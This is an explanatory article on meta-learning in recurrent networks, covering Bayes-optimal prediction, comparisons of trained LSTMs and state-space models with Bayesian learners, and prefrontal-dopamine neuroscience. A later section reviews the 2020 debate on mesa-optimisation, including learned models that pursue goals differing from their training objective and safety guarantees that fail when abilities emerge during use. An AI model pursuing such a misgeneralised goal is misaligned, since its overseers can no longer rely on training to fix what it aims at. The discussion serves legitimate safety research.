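Suppose one network trains on coins whose biases are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A second trains on two equally common kinds of coin, one that lands heads 25% of the time and one that does so 75% of the time. Both networks then receive three heads and one tail as input.

For the first network, one training sequence in 20 begins with heads, heads, tails, heads, and one in 30 begins with those four tosses and another head. After those four tosses, the best prediction for the probability of heads on the next toss is therefore (1/30)/(1/20) = 2/3. In general, the best prediction is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), where both counts are of the tosses so far.

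For the second network, the 75% coin produces this opening with probability 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 0.105, and the 25% coin with probability 0.25³ × 0.75, or about 0.012. The odds are nine to one in favour of the 75% coin, so the best prediction is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

| Toss | Heads, tails so far | Prediction after uniform biases | Prediction after biases of 0.25 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
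| Start | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Heads | 2, 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Tails | 2, 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Heads | 3, 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The counts of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic for both networks, because the order of the tosses makes no difference. The second network needs only the difference between the counts, like an agent playing the linked bandit arms, because each head multiplies its odds by three and each tail divides them by three. Two heads and no tails therefore give it the same odds as three heads and one tail, but the first network has to distinguish these cases. The information a state needs to contain thus depends on the tasks the network trained on as well as the data it has seen.

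The example also separates the prior from the evidence. Both networks could hold the counts 3 and 1 in their activations and still make different predictions, because their weights encode different ranges of coins. After ten heads in a row, the first would give heads a probability of 0.92 and the second 0.75. The second would never go above 0.75, even for a coin with heads on both sides. On the coins it trained on, however, its total log-loss over a sequence of any length is at most log 2 (about 0.69) more than that of a predictor given the coin's bias from the start.

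Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 cells on sequences of ten coin tosses. When they plotted its states in two dimensions, the points formed a lattice that closely resembled the grid of possible head and tail counts.

The argument carries over to tasks with actions, but the result depends on the outer loop's objective. If the network learns to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task, minimising log-loss produces Thompson sampling. The network then chooses each action with the probability that the expert would choose it, given the evidence so far. The outer loop has to maximise reward to produce a Bayes-optimal agent. In the bandit with an informative eleventh arm, an expert who knows the target never needs that arm, so a network trained to imitate such experts would not learn to use it.

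### Translating one machine's states into another's

Mikulik and colleagues tested whether trained networks resemble Bayes-optimal learners internally as well as in their behaviour. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, all with episodes of 20 steps. The prediction tasks involved coins, three-sided dice and two kinds of continuous measurement. The LSTMs had 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits. An LSTM carries two numbers per unit from one step to the next, so their states contained 64 and 512 numbers.

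On every task, the trained networks' predictions or rewards were virtually indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal learner. For the bandits, the researchers used Gittins indices as the standard. Ten training runs with different starting weights produced different behaviour at first, then converged on the same optimal behaviour.

For the internal comparison, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. One state machine simulates another if there is a rule, φ, that translates each state of the other machine into one of its own, so that:

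- given the same inputs, it passes through the translations of the other machine's states;
- from each translated state, it gives the same output as the other machine.

Suppose one machine keeps counts of heads and tails, and another records every toss in order. The counter can simulate the recorder, because counting the entries in a record gives the matching state, but the recorder can't simulate the counter, because the state "one head, one tail" would have to translate into both "heads, tails" and "tails, heads". Two machines are equivalent only if each can simulate the other, so these two aren't equivalent even though they make identical predictions. After 20 tosses, the counter has 21 possible states and the recorder has over a million.

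Real networks need an approximate version of this test. Mikulik and colleagues gave the LSTM and the Bayes-optimal learner the same inputs and reduced the LSTM's state to its two to four main directions of variation, as many as the optimal learner's state has numbers. These directions captured between 88% and 97% of the variation in the trained networks. The researchers then trained a small neural network to act as φ, and measured two things on new episodes:

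- **D_s**, the state dissimilarity, is the mean squared error between the translated states and the states that the other machine was actually in.
- **D_o**, the output dissimilarity, measures how much the outputs change when the translated state replaces the original one.

When Mikulik and colleagues translated LSTM states into Bayes-optimal states, D_s and D_o were both low. In the opposite direction, D_s was also low in almost all cases, but D_o was sometimes substantial. The Bayes-optimal learner could therefore simulate the LSTM well, but the reverse was not always true. They suspect that the LSTMs keep more information than the task requires. For example, an LSTM might be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, whereas a learner that only counts heads and tails would be in the same state after both.

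The direction that worked is the less demanding test. A machine that recorded every toss and predicted well would also pass it, because φ could do the counting. Only the other direction can distinguish a machine that counts tosses from one that records them all, and its results were mixed. Part of the discrepancy may come from the method. To put a Bayes-optimal state into the LSTM, the researchers used φ to set the LSTM's main directions of variation and left the rest at their average values. If the LSTM's output depended on the rest, D_o would rise even if the main directions matched perfectly. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that fully trained meta-learners and Bayes-optimal agents are computationally equivalent, but their results support only approximate equivalence, and support it more strongly in the direction that worked.

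### Untrained networks and flexible decoders

D_s often did not differ significantly between trained networks and untrained networks with random weights. This was a particular problem in the bandit tasks, where even the untrained networks had a low D_s.

Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights will very likely reach a different state after each different history, so its state is in effect a full record of its inputs. A flexible enough φ can compute the counts from that state.

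The running average from the first section does this with a single unit. With a = 0.5, the payouts 1, 1, 0 gave h = 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary, and the digits after the point are the three payouts in reverse order. A decoder given the number of payouts could extract the exact number of wins from h, although the unit uses h only as a rough estimate. So decoding a quantity from a network's state does not show that the network computes or uses it.

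D_o doesn't have the same weakness, because an untrained network's outputs are poor. But a low D_o in the easier direction adds little to the finding that the trained networks behave well.

One remedy is to restrict the decoder. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained LSTMs, transformers and other networks to predict the next symbol from processes with a hidden state. They decoded the activations using only an affine map, which takes weighted sums and adds constants, so it could not read the binary digits of h. The trained networks' activations mapped closely onto the exact Bayesian beliefs, while networks with random weights gave high errors. For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs formed a fractal inside a triangle, and the map recovered this pattern from the activations.

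Each of these networks was trained on a single process, so it had to infer a changing hidden state rather than which task it was in, but the Bayesian updating has the same form. Two of the processes cannot be generated by any model with a finite number of ordinary hidden states. For these two, the activations matched a more compact description taken from quantum theory or a generalisation of it. The summary in a network's state can therefore be any compact set of numbers that predicts what comes next, not only a list of probabilities for a set of possible situations.

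### Good scores from untidy states

Mikulik and colleagues studied only problems in which the hidden quantities stayed fixed. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* applied the simulation test to six kinds of task, several of which had hidden states that changed. D_s for translating towards the Bayes-optimal state was again low in untrained recurrent layers. After training, the standard RL² agents earned close to the best possible reward on most tasks. But D_s in the other direction remained high in the agents' recurrent layers, so the states of those layers varied in ways the Bayes-optimal belief did not determine.

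In one task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. The agent gets a reward of −100 for opening the tiger's door and 10 for finding the treasure. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and a hint that is right 70% or 80% of the time. The ideal belief state is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. With 80% accuracy, each hint multiplies or divides the odds by four. In a harder version, the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step, so old hints gradually become less informative.

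The researchers compared RL² with an agent that had the same layers but a different training objective. Its recurrent network learned only to predict the next observation and reward, through a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units. A separate policy network took this layer's output as input and learned from reward. The narrow layer came much closer to the Bayes-optimal belief than the corresponding layer in RL², so narrowness alone does not explain the match. Also training the recurrent network on reward brought no further improvement.

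The difference affected performance on the harder tasks. When the tiger moved and the hints were only 70% accurate, only the predictive agent came close to the best possible reward. On the bandit with the informative arm, RL² learned to play that arm first but did not use the answer consistently. The researchers say Wang and colleagues' earlier network may have succeeded because it received the answer in a structured code, while here the answer was only a number. The researchers also trained agents on the moving tiger with 70% accurate hints and tested them with 80% accurate ones. The predictive agent averaged −15.9, close to the best possible score, and RL² averaged −25.6.

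These results fit the theory's emphasis on prediction. Log-loss penalises every error in a probability, whereas reward depends only on the agent's actions. An agent trained on reward alone can do well with a poor estimate of the tiger's position, as long as it opens the right door.

### An agent that is told which task it is in

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tried to identify what an RL² agent's activations contain without decoding them. They suspected that the activations serve as a belief about which task the agent is in. To test this, they trained a control agent called RL¹. They reset its state after every episode, but from the second episode on they gave it the task's identity.

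The first environment was a two-armed bandit in which one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. Each of the ten pulls counted as an episode. RL² and RL¹ both averaged a total reward of 9.5. The second environment was a corridor with a goal at either the left or the right end and two episodes per task. Both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second, with a final average of 15.5 steps. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

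Alver and Precup conclude that RL² carries a belief about the task's identity between episodes. The experiment does show that RL² performs as well when it has to retain the task's identity as when it is given it.

The bandit score of 9.5 doesn't show how the agent remembers the task. Any agent that guesses once and then always chooses correctly gets this score, with half a point on average from the first pull and nine points from the rest. A simple learner could start with an estimate of 0.5 for each arm, move the estimate for the chosen arm towards each payout, and play the arm with the higher estimate. It would also score 9.5, without representing the two possible tasks. Because there were only two tasks, the agents had to remember only one bit.

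The control also works only because a single episode reveals the task. If the arms paid out 75% and 25% of the time, an agent that knew the task would win 75% of the time on the second pull. A Bayes-optimal agent that had seen one result would choose the better arm 75% of the time and win on 62.5% of pulls. RL¹ would then do better than RL² even if RL² held exactly the right belief. A belief state is most useful while the agent is still uncertain, and in these two environments the uncertainty ended after one episode.

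Alver and Precup use their account to explain both several reported failures of RL² on tasks outside its training range and its apparently model-based behaviour in the two-step task. They argue that an agent has to model the transitions and rewards to update a belief correctly. This is true only in a limited sense because, as with the latent-state strategy, the weights can store everything required for the update. The agent can therefore have an accurate belief without ever looking ahead to where its actions lead.

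### State-space models that keep a tally

State-space models are recurrent networks that update their state mainly by scaling the old state and adding a term for the new input. In selective state-space models, such as Mamba, the input also controls the scaling. This simple update makes it easier to see what the state contains.

Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, trained Mamba on random Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols. Every sequence had its own randomly drawn probabilities, so each was a new task. The Bayes-optimal prediction for a sequence of 0s and 1s is a rule known as Laplace smoothing:

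P(next symbol is j) = (n_j + β)/(n + 2β)

Here n is the number of earlier occurrences of the last k symbols in the same order, n_j is the number of those occurrences followed by j, and β depends on the distribution of chains. When β = 1, this is the coin rule applied separately to each context. For example, in the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 with k = 1, the last symbol is 1, and earlier 1s were followed twice by 1 and once by 0. The probability of another 1 is therefore (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

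A single layer of Mamba learned to match this rule closely, while a transformer needed two layers. Bondaschi and colleagues then looked at how a simplified version did it. Its state follows

H_t = a_t·H_{t−1} + (a term for the latest symbols),

and after training a_t was close to 1 at every step. The network thus kept everything it had added, which is what a tally requires. Other learned weights picked out the counts for the current context and ignored the rest. The researchers also proved that suitable weights can reproduce Laplace smoothing exactly when k = 1.

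To count transitions, the network has to combine the current symbol with the ones before it. Mamba does this with a convolution over a short window of recent inputs, which had to cover at least k + 1 symbols. The full model failed without the convolution, and a simplified version that kept the convolution and little else did as well as the full model.

In another experiment, a special symbol appeared on about 1% of steps and marked the start of a new chain. The trained network set a_t to zero at that symbol and to one everywhere else, so it cleared its counts exactly when they became useless. The weights held the rule for when to forget, and the state held the counts. This problem is easier than the changing dark room, where no signal marked the change.

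This is stronger evidence than decoding, because the researchers identified how the network adds to the counts, keeps them and reads them out. The result applies to a small model on a task that counting alone solves. Bondaschi and colleagues also proved that any recurrent network that follows the rule closely needs a state whose size, in bits, grows at least in proportion to 2^k. With k = 10, there are 1,024 contexts, each with its own counts. They did not analyse how gradient descent arrives at the solution.

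Counting suits quantities that stay fixed, but in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, Zhang and Xing (2026) consider tasks in which a hidden quantity changes over time and the network sees only noisy measurements of it. If the changes are linear and all the noise is Gaussian, the Kalman filter gives the best estimate for a known task. In the simplest case, where the hidden quantity drifts at random, the filter is the running average again, with a learning rate K_t that changes at first and then settles. It settles at about 0.62 if the typical drift per step is as large as the measurement noise, and at about 0.10 if the drift is a tenth as large. In a meta-learning problem, the network isn't given the speed of the drift, so it has to infer a suitable learning rate as it goes along.

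Zhang and Xing present a theorem that a selective state-space model trained on many such tasks approaches the Bayes-optimal prediction as the sequence gets longer. Much of their argument follows from the reasoning about log-loss. They use squared error, for which the best prediction is the average outcome given the data so far, and they assume that the network is expressive enough and that training finds the global optimum. The part specific to state-space models is weaker. Their construction of a Kalman filter needs K_t to depend on the step number, which they propose to store in the state. However, the matrices that set K_t in their model depend only on the current input, so K_t can't depend on a step number stored in the state.

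Zhang and Xing's experiments still support the conclusion for small problems. They trained a one-layer model with 16 state variables on 100,000 tasks, each with four hidden quantities and two measurements. On 1,000 new tasks, its error was close to that of a numerical approximation to the Bayes-optimal predictor. A single-layer linear transformer levelled off at a higher error. In their theory, Zhang and Xing treat transformers as predictors that pool past observations and ignore their order. This poorly describes the two-layer transformers that learned to count transitions.

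### Loops in the state of a maze agent

In most realistic tasks, nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal belief, so the activations can't be compared with it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, instead looked for regular patterns in the networks' states. In one set of experiments, agents made repeated attempts at unfamiliar 10-by-10 mazes, keeping their state between attempts and seeing only the 3-by-3 block of cells around them. Other agents played simple video games. The networks included GRUs, standard recurrent networks and Mamba.

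Once an agent had found a good route and was repeating it, its state settled into a closed loop, passing through the same sequence of values on each attempt. Some repetition is expected, because an agent that walks the same route receives the same inputs each time. But the loops were also stable, in that the state soon returned to the loop after the researchers disturbed the state or the agent's position, whereas small disturbances grew in networks with random weights.

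Each route produced its own loop, with similar routes producing similar loops. To test whether this affected behaviour, Li and colleagues identified the directions in the state that corresponded most closely to the route. They then put states from a well-adapted agent into the network, keeping those directions and randomising all the others. The agent skipped exploration and followed the best route immediately, and the typical time to settle fell from about 250 steps to about 50. When they randomised only the route-related directions, the advantage disappeared.

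Like replacing the dark-room agent's memory summary, this shows that the agent uses the information in its state, which decoding alone could not show. It also shows that a small part of the state holds nearly all the agent needs to know about the maze. Li and colleagues' experiments cover only the period after the agent has adapted, so they leave open how rewards move the state from its starting value to the right loop, which an account of the inner loop has to explain.

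## Learning, or only conditioning on observations? The dispute of 2020

A network with Bayes-optimal beliefs about its task is conditioning on its observations, in the ordinary sense of probability theory. In 2020, readers of the same experiments disagreed about whether this counts as learning and how worrying it is. The debate took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, and began with a post by Adam Scholl about an interview with Matt Botvinick. Botvinick directed neuroscience research at DeepMind and had worked on both of Wang and colleagues' papers.

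Botvinick explained the bandit experiments by describing a series of boxes, each with two buttons that release sweets with different probabilities. He said that a second learning algorithm, which his group had not designed, emerges when reinforcement learning trains a system with memory on a series of related tasks.

Scholl listed the conditions as memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar inputs, but this list omits some important details. In the premises that Wang and colleagues set out in 2018, the network also receives its own actions and rewards, and the tasks are related but not identical. The tasks have to differ because, if the left button were always better, the weights could store that fact and the network would have nothing to learn within a task. Botvinick's claim that nobody can prevent the effect under these conditions also goes too far, because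 most of the networks trained on Harlow's task in 2018 fell short of the highest performance.

Scholl called the result a relatively clear example of "mesa-optimization" and took it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimization. Other readers disputed this claim.

### What mesa-optimisation means

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, coined the term "mesa-optimisation" for when training produces a model that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the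 searching.

The worry is that the model's objective may differ from the one used in training. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would earn the same reward in training either way. In a building with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that had learned to look for red things would competently pursue the wrong goal.

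They also give a simple model of when training would favour internal search. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The outer loop has a total amount P of "optimisation power", measured in bits (one bit halves the number of remaining candidates). A model that can apply x bits of search to whatever situation it is in costs the outer loop f(x) bits to find. The outer loop divides the rest of its power among all N situations, so the best x is the one that maximises

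(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best x is 1, and search raises the total only from 500 to 500.5. With forty, the best x is 20, and search raises the total from 25 to 35. Search therefore helps more when there are more situations.

However, the bandit experiments fit this model badly. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 bandit episodes, but those episodes didn't require 20,000 different policies. When the arms are linked, for example, one rule based on a count is optimal for every episode. The variety in payout rates is therefore a weak reason to expect search inside the network.

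Hubinger and colleagues cited Wang and colleagues' 2016 paper and RL² as the existing research that seemed closest to producing mesa-optimisers. But they said it would be hard to tell whether a given model was one, because researchers can't easily interpret neural networks and there is no precise general definition of an optimiser.

### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, replied that the result followed from basic reinforcement learning theory. His argument runs roughly as follows:

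1. In these bandit problems, the best policy has to keep track of past rewards and base its choices on them.
2. It is unsurprising when reinforcement learning finds a near-optimal policy for the problem it trains on.
3. It is therefore unsurprising that the trained network uses past rewards to choose better.
4. Readers should not change their opinions much because of a result they should have expected.

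The first premise is sound because the payout rates are hidden. This makes the task a partially observable decision problem, in which a good policy generally depends on the history of observations.

Shah said that the second premise has many caveats, and the experiments support this. On the largest bandit problem, for instance, RL² performed worse than its architecture allowed. The premise is reasonable for a small bandit problem, but the success of such training was still worth reporting in 2016. Shah was objecting to readers in 2020 who treated that success as a discovery about what networks tend to become.

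The step from the third point to the fourth depends on which opinion is being tested. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that networks trained in this way contain an internal search, and expects improvement with frozen weights 95% of the time if there is a search and 90% of the time if there isn't. Seeing that improvement should raise their estimate from 20% to only about 21%. But if they had believed that a network with frozen weights couldn't improve at all, the same result should completely change their mind about that.

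Scholl answered that the researchers had been surprised, and that several of them had published on machine learning. Shah agreed that this was evidence against his view that the result would be obvious to people in the field, but he did not know why they had been surprised.

The two agreed on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Shah thought it reasonable to describe the network both as conditioning on observations and as giving rise to a separate learning algorithm. He also agreed that "learning", as he understood the word, takes place through changes in the activations, not the weights. He objected to how strongly readers had updated their beliefs.

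### Improvement, generality and search

Some of the disagreement came from treating separate claims as one. The least controversial claim is that behaviour improves while the weights are frozen. A test with frozen weights is enough to establish this, and Wang and colleagues ran one.

A bolder claim is that the network has acquired a general learning rule. Wang and colleagues called their network's procedure full-fledged reinforcement learning because it balances exploring with exploiting, represents value and gradually adjusts its policy. These abilities don't show that the rule is general, since a network trained only on slot machines that pay out 90% or 10% of the time could have all of them and still fail at any other task.

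A commenter, Vaniver, distinguished "task location" from "task learning". In task location, a system can already handle many environments and only has to work out which one it is in. In task learning, it gains new abilities. Vaniver classed the multi-armed bandit as task location. To show that a network has gone beyond task location, researchers have to test it on tasks that its training did not prepare it for. The recurrent network that kept collecting hearts after Kirsch made them subtract a point failed such a test. The transformer trained on thousands of scrambled digit tasks did much better on a test of this kind.

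To count as mesa-optimisation, the network must search over options in pursuit of a goal of its own. Behaviour alone can't establish that it does, since Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure. In the discussion, Hubinger agreed with Shah that the result was not new evidence for mesa-optimisation, because it was not evidence about the internal structure of models.

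That is slightly unfair to Wang and colleagues, who in 2018 did examine individual units in their networks. In a simulation of a task where monkeys had chosen between two targets, they found units that encoded the previous action, the previous reward and the current value of a choice. These recordings are evidence about what the state contains, but they don't show the network generating several options and comparing them, so Hubinger's conclusion still holds.

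Scholl suspected a search for two reasons. The first was that the network had behaved like a model-based learner on the two-step task, but the latent-state strategy would produce the same behaviour. The second was that Scholl found it difficult to imagine how the maze agent in RL² could find the exit quickly without something one could call searching. The agent does search in the sense that it walks around until it finds the target, but the definition requires the network to compare possible routes internally before it takes one. An agent can explore a maze well without doing this, by following learned habits about corridors and turnings and remembering where it has been.

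Evidence for internal search would have to come from interventions. Researchers could look for activations that represent several candidate plans and a score for each, then change one plan's score without changing the record of past events and see whether the network switches to that plan. Li and colleagues' maze experiment comes fairly close, since putting one agent's route information into the network made it follow that route. But a network that stores a single route and follows it would react the same way.

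Identifying the goal would require another test, in which the training objective and the suspected goal favour different actions. The network that kept collecting costly hearts seems to pass this test, since it behaves like the agent that walks to red things, but a fixed habit of moving towards hearts explains its behaviour without any search. A system can therefore pursue the wrong thing without being a mesa-optimiser in the strict sense.

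Some researchers concluded that the definition was too narrow. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes systems that search through options from systems, such as thermostats, that steer towards a result as they go. He does not want to reserve the word "optimisation" for either kind. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper that introduced mesa-optimisation and later led the comparison of LSTMs with Bayes-optimal learners, came to think the name was a mistake. He would have preferred something like "learned goal-directedness". A broader term covers more of the cases that people worry about, but also makes it easier to count a frozen bandit player as one of them.

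### Four hard examples

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold. Its behaviour depends on its observations, but it does no better on the hundredth cold evening than on the first. Even dependence on history isn't enough to make it a learner. Many thermostats switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so at 20 degrees it may be on or off depending on which limit the room reached last. This one bit of memory never makes the thermostat better at its job. A thermostat that kept a running average of how fast the room warms up, and used it to switch off at the right moment, could much more reasonably be described as learning.

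**A rule that repeats rewarded choices** is harder to classify. Nevan Wichers suggested in the comments that the network might be using a simple heuristic, such as usually picking the image that had recently led to the highest reward. The simplest rule of this type repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. On Harlow's task it is perfect from the second trial onwards, provided that the network can recognise the pictures. On arms that pay out 75% and 25% of the time, one can compare it with an agent that knows the arms are linked and keeps a net count of the results favouring each:

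| Trial | Chooses the better arm: repeat or switch | Chooses the better arm: net count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 84% |
| 6 | 75% | 90% |
| 22 | 75% | 99% |

The repeat-or-switch rule improves once and then stays at 75%, because it uses only the last trial. It arguably learns, but only a single bit. A writer known as Gwern replied to Wichers that researchers in this field usually argue for something richer than such a heuristic, in which the network tracks the sufficient statistics of the Bayes-optimal solution. The bandit results support Gwern, since the repeat-or-switch rule would have a regret of about 12.6 over 100 trials at these payout rates, far more than good bandit algorithms.

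A table that lists the next choice for every possible sequence of choices and payouts would behave exactly like the counting agent. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model of this kind, which learns the right output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimiser. Does the table learn within a task? Its choices improve with experience as much as the counting agent's do, and it qualifies as a reinforcement learning algorithm under the surveys' definition.

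Any fixed rule already determines its response to every possible history, so if it seems strange to call a lookup table learning because its answers were worked out in advance, the same objection applies in principle to any such rule. In practice, the difference is size. Before the 100th trial of a two-armed bandit there are 4^99 possible histories, or about 4 × 10^59. Wang and colleagues' 48-unit network had only about 10,000 weights, so it could not have contained a table of that size. If it counted the wins and losses for each arm, it would need to distinguish 171,700 cases at that point, and for linked arms a net count has only 100 possible values. A table built for 100 trials also has no entry for trial 101, whereas a counting rule can still give a response. This is a reason to care how a network produces its behaviour, even when two networks have behaved identically in every test so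 far.

**A network that tracks Bayesian counts** is the example closest to what researchers have found. It conditions on its observations, but estimating a coin's bias from tosses is also a standard example of learning in statistics. In *Meta-learned models of cognition*, Botvinick, Wang and others later wrote that meta-learning can construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms. The two descriptions are compatible here, which is presumably why Shah accepted both. The network can learn about the coin by updating its counts, without searching, having a goal or comparing plans.

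Demski gave a series of examples that shift gradually from conditioning on observations to learning. In a place where rain always lasts exactly two days, a system can predict the weather with that rule alone. If rain instead becomes more likely the longer it has rained, a frozen system's forecasts will improve over a rainy spell, which begins to look like learning. If the pattern itself changes from time to time, the system has to infer whether rain now comes in long spells, alternates with sun or follows some repeating sequence. A good model of all these possibilities starts to resemble a general learning algorithm. No particular step in this series turns conditioning into learning, and more varied training can move a network further along it.

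### The case for a strict definition and for a loose one

In the discussion, Mikulik suggested either avoiding the word "learning" or reserving it for its standard meaning in machine learning, updating a model's weights through optimisation. He pointed out that many tasks require a policy to respond to what it observes, and it can do this in very sophisticated ways without resembling the learning process of a reinforcement learning agent. To him, the word also suggested a lasting change.

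The best argument for this strict usage is that it distinguishes two very different processes. Gradient descent can change how a network responds to every future task, whereas a reset erases everything stored in the recurrent state. If every policy that uses its history counts as a learner, then nearly every competent agent in a partly hidden environment is one, and the word is no longer very informative. Shah made a similar point about search. If almost any interesting behaviour counts as search, then a generally intelligent system is a mesa-optimiser by definition, and no experiment can make that more or less likely.

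But a definition based on weights has trouble with fixed-weight networks. The error-correcting unit from the second section makes the same predictions whether it stores its estimate as a connection strength or as an activation, so it seems arbitrary to say that only one version learns. Requiring a lasting change doesn't solve this, because the experimenter usually decides how long a state lasts. Wang and colleagues cleared the state after every episode, while Duan and colleagues kept it for several.

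Mikulik's explanation of why training uses the state also makes the two processes look alike, because it implies that activations and weights can both track the task, though activations do so more conveniently. Hubinger had suggested that the network needs to learn internally because the outer loop updates the weights only after the episode. Mikulik replied that he would still expect a recurrent network to develop an inner procedure even if one updated the weights after every observation, because gradient steps are a poor way to keep track of a bandit. A recurrent state can move from "two wins, one loss" to "two wins, two losses" in a single update, but the weights that suit those two cases may be far apart. He guessed that MAML, which has to adapt by changing its weights, would arrange them so that a few gradient steps could make such moves, and thought this would be easy to test.

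The loose definition ignores where the change takes place. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), for example, groups in-context learning, continual learning and feedback control together as ways of using new data to update a model or its behaviour during deployment. This is too broad as a definition of learning, because even a thermostat uses feedback control. A narrower definition would also require the system to retain information from experience and use it to get better at the task. That excludes the ordinary thermostat but still includes the running average, the Bayesian counts, the table and, just barely, the repeat-or-switch rule. Including them seems acceptable, because one can then ask how much each system learns and how widely its rule applies.

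The loose usage also has a practical advantage, because someone who hears that a model "can't learn" once its weights are frozen may conclude that its abilities are fixed. The experiments show that abilities depending on information gathered during a task can still change. Vaniver saw a risk that a safety guarantee could fail if it relies on a system lacking some ability, since a system capable of task learning might acquire that ability in use. Limiting a system to task location might not help much either, because its developers could misjudge how many tasks it can already locate.

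## Brains: blocking plasticity and silencing activity in prefrontal cortex

An animal could learn from rewards by changing the connections between its neurons or by carrying information forward in their activity, and neuroscientists have evidence for both. On the standard account, dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. This signal, called the reward prediction error, changes connections in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also represents recent actions, recent rewards and the value of each option, which is most of the information a learning algorithm needs.

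In their 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex, Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal one. Their theory has three premises:

1. The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the parts of the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) and thalamus that connect to it. This network receives information about what the animal perceives, does and earns, and it produces actions and estimates of value.
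2. Dopamine adjusts the connections in this network through a model-free learning procedure.
3. The animal faces a series of related tasks, not a single one.

If all three hold, dopamine provides the outer loop by slowly shaping prefrontal connections over many tasks. The activity of the resulting network then carries out a second, faster learning process within each task.

The theory would explain why dopamine signals sometimes reflect knowledge of a task's structure, which a model-free learner shouldn't have. In the theory, dopamine signals the difference between the actual and predicted reward, and the prediction comes from the prefrontal network, which has learned the structure. Wang and Kurth-Nelson therefore predict that inactivating the prefrontal cortex would remove this knowledge from the dopamine signal. They also predict that disrupting dopamine early in training would hinder the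 development of model-based behaviour in tasks such as the two-step task.

### Two simulations of animal experiments

Wang and Kurth-Nelson compared their networks with animals in several simulations, looking for similar patterns of behaviour and activity without fitting the networks closely to the data. One simulation used a task in which monkeys had chosen between two targets that sometimes paid out juice. A target became more likely to pay the longer the monkey ignored it. In the simulation, the probability was

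p = 1 − (1 − p_0)^(n+1),

where p_0 is the target's basic rate and n is the number of trials for which the agent has passed it over. Suppose the basic rates are 0.4 and 0.1. After four choices of the better target in a row, the other has a 41% chance of paying and is worth a visit. A good strategy is to divide choices between the targets roughly in proportion to the rewards they yield, which psychologists call matching.

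The monkeys matched their choices to the rewards, and so did the network with its weights frozen, even at basic reward rates it had not been trained on. The network's units also encoded the same quantities as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex.

This shows that activity alone can produce matching, but not that monkeys match this way, because their synapses, the connections between neurons, were free to change during the task. Fruit flies match too, and *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* explains their behaviour by a rule for changing synapses. The flies' choices also depended on rewards from several past trials. The researchers consider it unclear whether flies and mammals share a mechanism, so neither matching nor a long memory for rewards is good evidence about where an animal stores what it has learned.

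Another simulation led to a new interpretation of an experiment that had seemed to support the standard account of dopamine. Rats chose between a safe lever, which always gave a small reward, and a risky lever, which gave a large reward with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.125. When the experimenters blocked dopamine as one lever delivered a reward, the rats chose that lever less often. When they triggered dopamine after the risky lever gave no reward, the rats chose it more often. The obvious explanation is that dopamine had changed the rats' synapses.

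Wang and Kurth-Nelson built a network that received the prediction error as an input in place of the reward. After training, they froze its weights and altered this input. For example, they subtracted 4 from the prediction error whenever the risky lever delivered its reward of 4. The network's preferences shifted much as the rats' had, even though its weights were fixed. In an animal, dopamine might therefore both change synapses over many tasks and signal the latest reward to the prefrontal network.

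The simulation shows that the rat data are compatible with both explanations. To choose between them, one could trigger or block dopamine while blocking synaptic plasticity. If the rats' preferences still shifted, the effect would have to come from activity or from a kind of plasticity that the block missed.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues activated or inhibited dopamine neurons in mice at the end of trials in their version of the two-step task. Neither had any effect on the next choices of these highly trained mice, although real rewards had a strong effect. The mice must have learned about the reward through something other than dopamine, for instance its taste, which Wang and Kurth-Nelson had also suggested as a possible input. The result fits the basic form of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory, in which the prefrontal network uses rewards directly and dopamine acts more slowly. It is harder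 to reconcile with the idea that dopamine-driven changes in synapses cause the mice's trial-by-trial adjustments.

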